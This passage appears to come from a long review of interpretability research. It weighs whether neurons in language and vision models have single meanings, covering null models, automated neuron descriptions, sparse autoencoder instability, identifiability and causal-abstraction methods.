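A null model should resemble the real case in everything except the structure in question. The choice of null model can change the result. Heap and colleagues found that copies with newly randomised weights resembled the trained models more closely than copies from before training did. They suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, which their randomisation preserved. If so, a researcher who used only the copies from before training might have attributed to learning a difference that came from the size of the weights.

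The table suggests a comparison for each of the main instruments.

| Instrument | Null model | If the null model does as well |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | Top examples for random directions in the same layer | Neurons are no easier to read than other directions |
| Written description of a neuron | A made-up unit with examples from several unrelated neurons | The describer can find a link between almost any examples |
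| Probe | The same probe on a network with random weights | The information was already easy to read from the input |
| SAE | An SAE on a random network, or one with frozen parts | The score doesn't depend on what the network, or the SAE, has learned |
| Patching along a trained direction | The same search with the examples' labels shuffled | The search can produce an effect without finding the concept |
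| Natural language autoencoder | Descriptions of activations from other texts | The description is too general or is guesswork |

### Comparisons for the neuron audits

The same precautions apply to the evidence for single neurons. thezvi quotes Cammarata's list of reasons a neuron might look mixed, which includes bad tools and bad explanations. Both can also make a mixed neuron seem to have a single meaning. A person who has learned to look for shared meanings will find more real ones, but will probably also invent more.

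The right null model depends on the claim. To test whether training made neurons readable, an auditor could compare them with neurons in a network with random weights. To test whether neurons are better units than other directions, she would need to compare them with random directions from the same layer, because Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that these were about as easy to interpret as neurons. To test whether most neurons have one main meaning, she could mix made-up units into the sample and have someone judge them all without knowing which are real.

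The last comparison matters because an auditor's false positives inflate the total. If a share $\pi$ of neurons really have one main meaning, the share that the auditor reports is

$$q = \pi s + (1-\pi)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Hindustan Times gives $q$ as about 70% for GPT-2 XL. Suppose the auditor recognises 95% of the neurons that have one main meaning. If he also mistakes 5% of the mixed neurons for neurons with one main meaning, the true share with one main meaning is about 72%. If he mistakes half of the mixed neurons, the true share is about 44%. If he mistakes 70% of them, the result is compatible with no neuron having one main meaning.

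Some reported results suggest that the false-positive rate is not that extreme. Someone who could find a single meaning in anything would have passed both versions of InceptionV1's last layer, but Cammarata passed only the retrained one. However, he made the two judgments years apart, so his standards may have changed.

The random text in the companion paper is also a null model, though an easy one to beat. The paper's test with synthetic passages is harder to pass by accident, because a passage based on an invented link is unlikely to activate a neuron more strongly than anything in a very large corpus. But if a neuron has two unrelated meanings, a description of either one could pass that test.

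## Whether better tools or looser descriptions explain the new neuron results

In 2023, Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI produced good automated descriptions for 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons. He now judges that about 70% of them have one main meaning. The model's weights haven't changed since then, so researchers must have become better at finding meanings, or more willing to accept loose ones, or both.

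### How OpenAI scored its descriptions

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) explained their method in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, wrote each description from a few passages with the neuron's activation marked on every token. A second model then simulated the neuron from the description alone, guessing token by token how strongly it would fire on other passages, on a scale from 0 to 10. The team scored the description by the correlation between the guesses $g_t$ and the real activations $a_t$, where $t$ numbers the tokens and a bar marks an average:

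$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(g_t - \bar{g})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (g_t - \bar{g})^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, 5,203 (1.7%) had a description that scored above 0.7.

Hindustan Times describes this as the share of neurons that Cammarata "had managed to interpret", but a neuron could have one obvious meaning and still score poorly. GPT-4 might miss the pattern in a handful of passages, or the simulating model might predict the activation on the wrong word even with a good description. Bills and colleagues also had people write descriptions, and these scored poorly too, so GPT-4's limited ability to write descriptions can't be the whole explanation. Either most of the neurons had no good short description, or good descriptions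 often scored poorly.

A year earlier, Anthropic researchers had found a much higher figure using a different standard. They were testing SoLU, a change to the non-linear step in a network's MLPs that they hoped would make neurons easier to interpret. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a LessWrong post about the work, a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of neurons without the change and 60% with it.

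These models differ from GPT-2 XL, so the comparison is rough. But if GPT-2 XL is similar, replacing the automated score with a person's quick judgment would raise the figure from 1.7% to about 35% without any improvement in tools. Better tools and longer inspection would then account for at most the rise from 35% to 70%, and some of that could come from loosening the standard further.

The SoLU work also gives a reason not to treat the share of readable neurons as a measure of progress. The new activation function may have hidden some features, making them harder to interpret than before. Engineers could therefore increase the number of readable neurons while making the rest of the network more obscure.

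### Three figures and three standards

Cammarata's figure for the newer model Qwen3-32B is higher still. In a preliminary audit, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results in much larger models, such as Kimi K3. thezvi points out that nobody has shown a rise from 1.7% to 90% in a like-for-like comparison.

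| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neurons | Neurons | Neuron poles |
| Number checked | All 307,200 | A random 500 | A preliminary sample |
| Judge | An automated score | Cammarata, with AI tools | Cammarata's team, with newer tools |
| Standard | Guessed activations correlate above 0.7 with real ones | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
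| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The sample of 500 neurons is large enough to keep sampling error small. For a share of 70%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 500} \approx 0.02$, so random sampling could have moved the result by about 4 points either way. Changing the rule for what counts as one meaning could move it much further.

Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the Qwen figure look better against the GPT-2 figure than it should. A neuron that fires positively on rental contracts and negatively on birdsong has two unrelated meanings, but an auditor who counts poles records two clean units. If 90% of poles are readable and a neuron's two poles are independent, both are readable in only 81% of neurons. There is still a good argument for counting poles separately, since a negative activation reverses what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

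The Qwen audit also has no category for a pole with two unrelated jobs. Its categories of one job, two related jobs and "not yet understood" add up to about 100%. An auditor who sees an apparently arbitrary mixture must either find a link or label it "not yet understood". This fits Cammarata's view that calling a neuron polysemantic often means only that nobody has explained it yet. It also means the audit could not confirm superposition, whatever the neurons were like.

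To separate the effect of better tools from that of looser standards, someone would have to change one at a time. OpenAI published its 2023 descriptions, so a judge could grade them by the 2026 standard. Cammarata could also write new descriptions for his 500 neurons and score them by the 2023 method, using the original simulating model. If most of them scored above 0.7, better descriptions would explain most of the rise. If only a few did, the change of standard would be the more likely explanation, although he could reasonably object that the old simulating model was too weak to use a good description. Repeating the test with a newer model would address that objection.

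### Descriptions that fit too much

A loose description can be hard to recognise because it fits nearly everything that activates the neuron. For example, a neuron might fire on 100 of 10,000 images, while its description fits 1,000 images, including 95 of those 100. The description's coverage, the share of the neuron's firings it accounts for, is 95%. Its precision, the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron, is 95 out of 1,000, or 9.5%.

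An auditor who reads only the top examples sees the description's coverage but not its precision. Nearly every picture on her list fits the description, but the 905 pictures that fit it without activating the neuron are not on the list.

The 2023 score penalises both kinds of error. When firings are rare and we record each one simply as yes or no, the correlation is roughly

$$\rho \approx \sqrt{\text{coverage} \times \text{precision}}$$

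For the broad description this gives $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.095} \approx 0.30$ (the exact value is 0.28), well short of 0.7. However, a description that is too narrow can pass. If it fits only 50 images, all of them among the 100 on which the neuron fires, its precision is 100% and its coverage 50%, for a correlation of about 0.71. The other 50 firings could have a completely different meaning. So we can't treat even the 5,203 successes of 2023 as neurons with a single meaning.

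The mixture of test images makes a large difference. Suppose we test the broad description on the 100 images that activate the neuron and on 100 random images that don't. It fits 95 of the first group and only about nine of the second, so a judge who relies on it is right 93% of the time. The description hasn't changed, but a test with equal numbers of each kind makes a precision of 9.5% look like a success. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues reported for telling activating passages from random text is therefore compatible with very broad descriptions. (OpenAI's standard version of the 2023 score also mixed top passages with random ones, which would have flattered broad descriptions to some degree.)

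Hyperdimensional uses an imaginary neuron to show how tempting a broad description can be. The neuron fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin. These seem unrelated, but Italy produces all of them. That may be the neuron's real meaning, and it is the kind of insight that Cammarata says researchers missed. But Italy also produces spectacles, pasta and coffee machines. If the neuron doesn't fire on those, "made in Italy" covers the list but has poor precision. *What are polysemantic neurons* recommends the same check for the idea that a cat-and-car neuron detects sleekness.

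The length of a description is a poor measure of how loose it is. Cammarata's description of one neuron, a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative, is long and sounds fanciful, but it rules out a great deal. A tester could write one story in which the expensive product works better and another in which the bargain works better but the buyer feels nothing. If the description is right, the neuron should not activate on either.

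Learned features can have the same fault, as the "God" feature in Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* did, so a tendency to overrate descriptions doesn't favour either picture. But it means Cammarata's supporters can't compare the 90% with the failures of rival methods until somebody has checked both equally thoroughly.

### When the meaning depends on the text

Even a description that is precise on one collection of text can fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They took several collections of text, including Wikipedia, books and questions from the website Quora, and found the sentences in each that most activated a given neuron. The top sentences from one collection often shared an obvious theme, but the same neuron seemed to have a different theme in another collection.

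"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traced the illusion to two causes. A collection of text covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and sentences from one collection tend to lie near each other in BERT's activation space. Within such a region, the sentences furthest along any direction are often close neighbours and so resemble one another. Combinations of neurons produced the same illusion, so a convincing theme in a neuron's top sentences was not evidence that the neuron was a natural unit.

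Someone who studied the imaginary Italian neuron in motoring magazines would label it "sports cars", and someone who used medical journals would label it "insulin". Each would find strong, consistent examples, but both labels would be wrong. The neuron has a single meaning, which someone with both collections might discover. A change in a neuron's apparent meaning from one set of texts to another is therefore strong evidence against the labels but weaker evidence that the neuron is mixed. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that the neurons encoded something far more complex than a single simple concept.

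The risk is smaller in 2026 because researchers search much more varied text. The companion paper to Cammarata's essay used a corpus of 10 billion tokens. But an auditor who writes a description from one corpus and tests it on other passages from the same corpus could still fall for the illusion, since both sets of passages leave out the same kinds of text.

### The critics and Cammarata's replies

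Reactions to the October essay varied widely. In a post that thezvi quotes, Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that its publication might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, mentions a researcher who called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. Ball was more cautious when he wrote at length in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, where he warned that Cammarata may well be wrong, or may be right about the discovery but wrong about what it means.

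Leo Gao, who co-wrote the 2023 scoring paper with Cammarata, reportedly thought the essay was "fine". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions, according to IBTimes UK. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon had predicted that the news would force even Yudkowsky to lower his estimate of the chance of disaster. thezvi thinks Yudkowsky did lower it, but not by much. These reactions are mostly about how important the result would be, and they do little to settle whether the descriptions are too loose.

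Neel Nanda thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. For example, Cammarata counts one meaning with offshoots for the neuron for "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", while a stricter reader could count two or three. They could agree on every input that activates the neuron, and on the order in which it learned them, and still classify it differently. If many neurons are like this one, the 90% figure depends more on the definition than on anything an instrument could reveal.

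Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, and this problem would remain even under the strictest definition. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and about 3.3 million poles. If 2–4% of the poles are not yet understood, roughly 65,000 to 130,000 remain unexplained. A random sample can't rule out rare exceptions among the rest either. If an auditor checked 500 neurons and found no hidden second role, the true share with one could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, which would be nearly 10,000 neurons in Qwen3-32B.

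Cammarata replies to the charge of looseness partly by changing the question. When a neuron has two or three meanings, he would count them as one group, because the network put them together for being similar. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he goes further and says he used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", but now thinks of them more as control flow, the part of a program that determines which steps run next. In his view, a neuron often opens or closes a region of the network. He calls whether it has one meaning "almost the wrong question" and thinks it is better to ask what it lets through and keeps out.

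This is a serious reply. A ticket barrier has one job even if the passengers who go through it have nothing else in common. But if the number of meanings is the wrong thing to count, that also undercuts the headline figures, including the 90%, because they rely on that count. To support the new view, Cammarata needs an audit of what neurons do. The companion paper grouped activations by computational role, which is a step towards such an audit. Its results are better evidence than the October percentages because they depend less on a reader's sense of which topics belong together.

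### An audit that could decide it

A better audit could settle much of this disagreement. Nanda and Cammarata would agree in advance on a strict and a loose rule for counting meanings, and a third party would apply both to randomly drawn neurons. If the share of neurons with one main meaning fell from 90% under the loose rule to 85% under the strict one, the definition would hardly matter. If it fell to 40%, Nanda would be right that much of the result depended on the definition.

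The judges should not know whose theory a given result would help, or whether the examples come from a real neuron or a made-up mixture of several. At least two judges should assess each neuron independently. Where they disagree about how many meanings a neuron has, the auditors should publish the disagreement instead of settling it in discussion, because it shows how much the final percentage depends on the choice of judges.

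Researchers should test a description on inputs from a different source than those used to write it, to guard against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found. They should choose some of these inputs because they fit the description, whether or not the neuron fires on them. This measures precision directly, and a language model can easily write such inputs. In the earlier example, the neuron would fire on only nine or ten of every 100 images that fit the broad description.

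Auditors also need to sample weak activations, where a second meaning is most likely to escape notice. Tigges and colleagues have a reasonable argument for giving these less weight, because their model's prediction error rose by only 2.9% when they removed most of its weak activations. But that figure is an average over ordinary text, so a weak activation that mattered in one passage out of a million would barely change it. Drawing examples from every level of activation and reporting the results for each level would be fairer, and would show readers where a description stops working.

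The auditors could test how specific the descriptions are by giving a judge one description and the activations of 20 neurons from the same layer, then asking which neuron it describes. A judge who guessed at random would be right 5% of the time. The other 19 neurons should have similar top examples, because a judge could easily tell a neuron for rental contracts from one for birdsong even with a description as loose as "legal documents". If all 20 respond to legal text, that description is nearly useless, but "clauses about returning a deposit" might still identify the right neuron.

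Lastly, the auditors should switch each neuron off, or turn it up, and see whether people who have read its description can predict how the output changes. The present description of the Llama neuron that promotes the name "John" would fail this test, but a better one would pass. A neuron that lets unrelated things through for a single purpose should also do well, even if it looks mixed on every list of top examples. This test would therefore give Cammarata's idea of neurons as control flow its best chance of beating the older way of counting meanings.

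## Whether complete measurement would single out one theory

Suppose Nanda and Cammarata agreed on a rule for counting meanings, and auditors recorded every weight and activation in a network and applied the rule to every neuron. Nanda and Cammarata could still disagree about whether neurons are the right units, because a description using other directions might fit the same records equally well. If so, more measurements of the same kind would not help anyone choose between the descriptions.

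Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, calls a question about a mechanism identified if every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer, and partially identified if the evidence only narrows the answer to a range. McCormick is writing about sciences in which researchers observe a mechanism only through its effects. In the nineteenth century, disease clustered around foul air and dirty water, which fitted both the theory that bad air caused it and the theory that germs did. More cases of the same kind would not necessarily have settled the question, because doctors needed evidence that separated the effects of foul air from those of germs.

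Researchers can measure every value inside an open network, but they still have to infer from those values what the network's parts are and what each part does. More than one set of parts may fit the same values.

### Rotating a layer

The simplest example is a network whose layers only multiply and add. It turns an input $x$ into activations $h$ and then into an output $y$:

$$h = W_1 x, \qquad y = W_2 h$$

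Now rotate the activations by a matrix $R$ and change the next weights to undo the rotation, which is what $R^T$ does:

$$y' = (W_2 R^{T})(R W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x = y$$

The output is the same for every input, although the neurons may now respond to quite different things.

In the earlier example, cats produce the activations (1, 1) and cars produce (1, −1). Suppose the next layer adds the two numbers to score "cat" and subtracts the second from the first to score "car". Each picture then scores 2 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. Rotating the activations by 45° turns cats into (1.41, 0) and cars into (0, −1.41), so each neuron now responds to only one kind of picture. If the next layer's weights are rotated to match, the scores are still 2 and 0. Inspecting the two networks would show that their neurons differ, but the difference doesn't change what either network does. No axis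 is special here, so it makes little sense to ask whether the neurons are the real units.

With a ReLU after the first layer, the counter-rotation no longer restores the output. The ReLU turns the original activations for a car from (1, −1) into (1, 0), and the car score is 1. In the rotated network it turns (0, −1.41) into (0, 0), and the car score is 0. The scores differ because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes different from other directions. Two kinds of change still leave the output the same, and neither mixes one neuron with another. A researcher can reorder the neurons, or multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

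This is a good reason to start with neurons when studying an MLP, but it does not show that each neuron has one meaning. In the original network, the first neuron has an activation of 1 for both cats and cars, with or without the ReLU.

The stronger claim, called the privileged basis hypothesis, is that the non-linear step encourages training to align independent features with neurons. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, accept that this could happen but point to many features that do not align. They show a neuron in InceptionV1 that seems to respond to both dog noses and metal poles, and one in GPT-2 Medium that responds to both commas in lists and words such as "small" and "lame". Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe most of the evidence for the hypothesis, such as unusually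 large activations on single neurons, as indirect.

The residual stream has no non-linear step of its own, so researchers have to find its directions some other way, and many have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### Dictionaries that disagree

If an SAE finds a network's own features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights.

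The order of entries in the list is arbitrary, so they paired entries one to one to maximize overall similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of entries were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of entries without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's entries still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher with only one SAE could therefore miss an interpretable feature because of the seed.

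The SAEs might disagree because training gets stuck before it reaches the best dictionary, or because several dictionaries are equally good. A better training method could make them agree only in the first case. Paulo and Belrose favour the first kind of explanation because the SAE's loss has many local optima (solutions that no small change improves). Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

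Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of the second. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again varying only the seed, and counted how many of the other 95 SAEs each entry reappeared in. About 52% of entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable share fell early in training but then stayed at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

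The unstable entries were active less often than the stable ones and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing four times as many of them still damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable entries did. But they were not random, since as a group, the unstable entries in one SAE covered almost the same part of activation space as those in another.

Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example of this by placing 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 squeezed into a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Entries for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found the region they shared. As in the linear layer, the SAEs could agree on a space but not on its axes.

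The team acknowledges that real unstable features may have other causes as well. The region these features share is also large. Its effective size is roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable features, so agreement about it is much less informative than agreement about a plane.

### Blue squares

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features researchers get. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether any size gives a unique and complete list of features that do not break down further. They compared eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, by moving entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some entries improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because they repeated what the smaller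 SAE already contained, so the team had to replace the related entries in the smaller SAE with them.

Some of these repeats resembled several entries in the smaller SAE at once. To see whether they were compounds, the team trained another SAE, with only 2,304 entries, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. It split the entry for Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Overall, the new SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions.

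Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes in separate, perpendicular directions. An SAE with six entries can describe a blue square with "blue" and "square", each at strength 1. An SAE with nine entries can have one for each combination and describe the same blue square with "blue square" alone, at strength $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.41$. Both reconstructions are exact, but the sparsity penalty is proportional to 2 for the first SAE and 1.41 for the second. Training therefore favours compound entries when the SAE has enough entries for them, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

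Unlike in the case of the plane with no axes, the loss here singles out one answer, but that answer depends on a penalty and a dictionary size that the researcher chose. A better training method would find "blue square" more reliably.

Measuring the rest of the network may still settle the question. An SAE is trained only on activations, but complete measurement also covers the weights that later layers apply to them. If later layers respond to blue in the same way whatever the shape, that supports separate features for colour. Leask and colleagues leave open whether a network has a single natural set of units, but their experiments show that SAEs do not find one, at least in the two fairly small models they studied.

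### Many circuits for one small function

Researchers can check every possible circuit in a small enough neural network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested two common ways of explaining a network.

They first looked for circuits, subsets of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label its neurons with logical operations, such as AND and OR, so that the labels were consistent with the activations and with one another. They found 45,543 labellings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

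They also worked in the other direction. They started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

Some of the choice between theories comes from deciding which activations count as "on". If a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts any activation above 0 as "on" will call the neuron OR, and one who counts only 2 as "on" will call it AND. Both labels fit the neuron by itself, and the next layer may not rule out either one.

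These numbers depend on what Méloux and colleagues counted as an explanation. They assumed that each neuron's role is a logical operation with two possible values, and that a circuit explains a behaviour if it can produce that behaviour alone. Without the first assumption, we can replace two rival labels with one accurate description, "this neuron adds its inputs". And 85 circuits can each produce a behaviour alone without contradicting one another. They conflict only if someone claims that one of them is *the* mechanism, which researchers often do after finding just one.

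As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. A language model has far more neurons but also has to learn far more, so we can't infer from these experiments how many explanations it would have. A network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones was larger than the logic networks, and its last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

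### When any algorithm fits

The search that starts from an algorithm belongs to a framework called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a way to avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. The researcher replaces a value in the algorithm with the value it has for another input, makes the matching change in the network, and checks whether the two outputs agree. The share of cases in which they agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

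To make the matching change, she needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Let $\phi$ be a reversible map that puts an activation into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. She takes the activation $h_b$ from the run she wants to change and $h_s$ from the other run, copies those coordinates across and maps back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_b),\, \phi(h_s))\big)$$

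If $\phi$ leaves the activations alone, the variable has to sit on particular neurons. If $\phi$ is a rotation, it can lie along any directions. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens when $\phi$ can be any reversible function. They proved that a perfect match then exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
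- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Since every input produces a distinct activation, $\phi$ can work like a lookup table. It can recover the two inputs from their activations, look up the algorithm's output after the swap, and return an activation that leads to that output. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network contributes little more than a record of its input.

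The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. But Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps and tested them on new examples. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The two smallest language models they tried could not do this, but the trained maps still matched an algorithm for the task to them. The match was perfect for randomly initialised models.

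Flexible maps also removed a difference between layers. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, rotations had worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the variables were harder to reach there. With flexible maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. One algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which the team attributes to the maps still not being powerful enough.

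### Restricting the map

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the largest language model that Sutter's team tested on the sentence task, rotations came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. This contrast between trained and untrained models is more informative than a perfect score from a flexible map.

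Allowing only rotations also assumes that the network represents causal variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks have non-linear representations of causal variables, but that nobody had yet found one in a pretrained language model. A researcher who makes this assumption could miss a non-linearly represented variable in a larger model.

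Rotations can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before. The model also has a separate direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. A map that rotates the activations can use a direction halfway between these two. Copying the activation along that direction from a sentence about a woman to one about a man also pushes the verb towards the plural, and a large enough push changes "is" to "are". The model then seems to use gender to choose the verb, even though it never does.

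This resembles the dormant path described earlier, except that here the model normally uses the direction that changes the output. The team reports finding such features in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

A map that allows only whole neurons would avoid the mistake in the imaginary model, since copying the extra neuron alone changes nothing. This restriction is an advantage of the neuron picture because it makes the picture's claims easier to refute, but it doesn't make them true. In the network that compared pairs of inputs, whole neurons generally gave the worst match, even though the team searched for the best sets of neurons. At least in that tiny network, the variables seem to have been spread across neurons.

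Once researchers restrict the map, they can defend claims conditional on that restriction, such as "among rotations, this algorithm fits the trained network and not the random one". They can't claim unconditionally that the network runs the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable. To establish that, a researcher has to assign each variable its own separate part of the network.

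### Preferring simple or stable explanations

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits, but in the XOR case Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation by sparsity. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a quite different account. Simplicity also depends on what we count. A single entry for "blue square" is simpler than separate entries for "blue" and "square" if we count active entries, but separate entries are simpler if we count the whole dictionary, which then needs six entries instead of nine.

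Weighing a map's simplicity against its accuracy is even harder. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which can also be flexible enough to learn the answer themselves, and never agreed on a solution. They can report accuracy at every level of complexity instead of choosing a single cut-off. For the sentence task, the complexity needed for a perfect match fell during training, which is evidence about what the network learned, whichever cut-off we prefer.

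Stability is a better guide for SAEs. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same across training runs, such as the space that a group of features spans even when the individual features vary. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, but many descriptions still scored well.

But SAEs can agree because they share a bias, much as Riccioli's colleagues agreed about the width of Sirius. The older type, with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, had almost no unstable features but explained only 83% to 86% of the variance, compared with 89% for the main type in the study. SAEs with the same penalty could also agree perfectly on "blue square".

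A stable feature or space is therefore a repeatable finding about the network as measured with one kind of SAE. Researchers can build on it, but they can't conclude that the network itself uses that feature as a unit. If a feature is unstable, they can't even call it a repeatable finding, however good its description is.

### Keeping several descriptions

The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks might coexist in the same way, and that this need not bother a practical researcher.

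Even an exact description may not be the most useful one. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions, and within each region it only multiplies and adds. Black and colleagues point out that a list of these regions, with the calculation for each, would describe the network completely. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and they accept that such a description is worth the effort only if it lets researchers predict more than a description in terms of directions does.

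Two descriptions can both be correct only if they imply the same result for every experiment. The rotated and unrotated linear networks do, once we translate between them. If one account implies that removing a direction will change the verb and another implies that it won't, a researcher can remove the direction and find out which account is wrong.

This reply does little to weaken predictions and repairs, since a corrected answer stays corrected whatever vocabulary we use to describe the model. It weakens claims that something is absent much more. A company that finds no feature for deception in one dictionary has learned little if an equally good dictionary would divide the same activations differently.

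Complete measurement would settle some questions in the dispute over neurons, but others also depend on the definitions researchers choose. Switching off a neuron has the same effect on an output whichever units a researcher prefers. Whether the neuron's later meanings grew out of earlier ones also has one answer, once researchers fix a measure of closeness. The number of meanings it has depends on the rule used to count them.

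## What a claim about internal structure should have to show

A researcher who says that a neuron detects V shapes might mean only that its activation indicates whether a picture contains a V. She might also mean that the network relies on this activation to recognise cats, or that the neuron performs one step of a procedure that other networks learn too. These claims need different evidence. If she doesn't say which one she is making, readers may accept a stronger claim than the one she is prepared to defend.

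Several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose standards that would make this harder. Most of these standards concern single components, so researchers have to do some extra work to apply them to an account of how a whole network is organised.

### Five claims of increasing strength

1. The information is present: someone can read from the activations whether the picture contains a V.
2. The network uses the information: changing the activation changes the answer.
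3. The component has a stated role: it detects Vs and passes the result to later neurons for cats and cars, for example.
4. The roles form a mechanism: the components depend on one another in the way the explanation describes.
5. The mechanism recurs with other inputs, in other training runs or in other models.

Hu and colleagues give six principles, numbered from zero, for moving from weaker claims to stronger ones. Principle zero is that measurement choices are part of the evidence. For example, the result of activation patching can depend on how a researcher corrupts the input and which score she uses. If an effect appears when she sets a neuron to zero but not when she sets it to its average, she has to report both results.

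The next principle is to treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. A researcher whose tool displays neurons may get readable results and conclude that the network is organised by neuron, without having tried any other unit. Hu and colleagues want her to check the neighbouring levels. If she finds a selective neuron, she should test whether the rest of the layer can do the same job without it, and if she finds a pattern across a whole layer, whether a few neurons are enough to produce it. Neither side in the dispute over neurons can then treat its own unit as the default that the other has to disprove. But the principle sets no threshold, so two teams could both follow it and still disagree.

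Showing that a network uses a component doesn't establish the component's role. Experiments on songbirds illustrate why. When researchers suddenly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird immediately sings worse, but after permanent damage to the same region, its singing recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream, so the immediate effect is a poor guide to what the silenced region does. To establish a role, a researcher has to say what operation the component performs, then predict which later quantities should change when she interferes with it and which should not.

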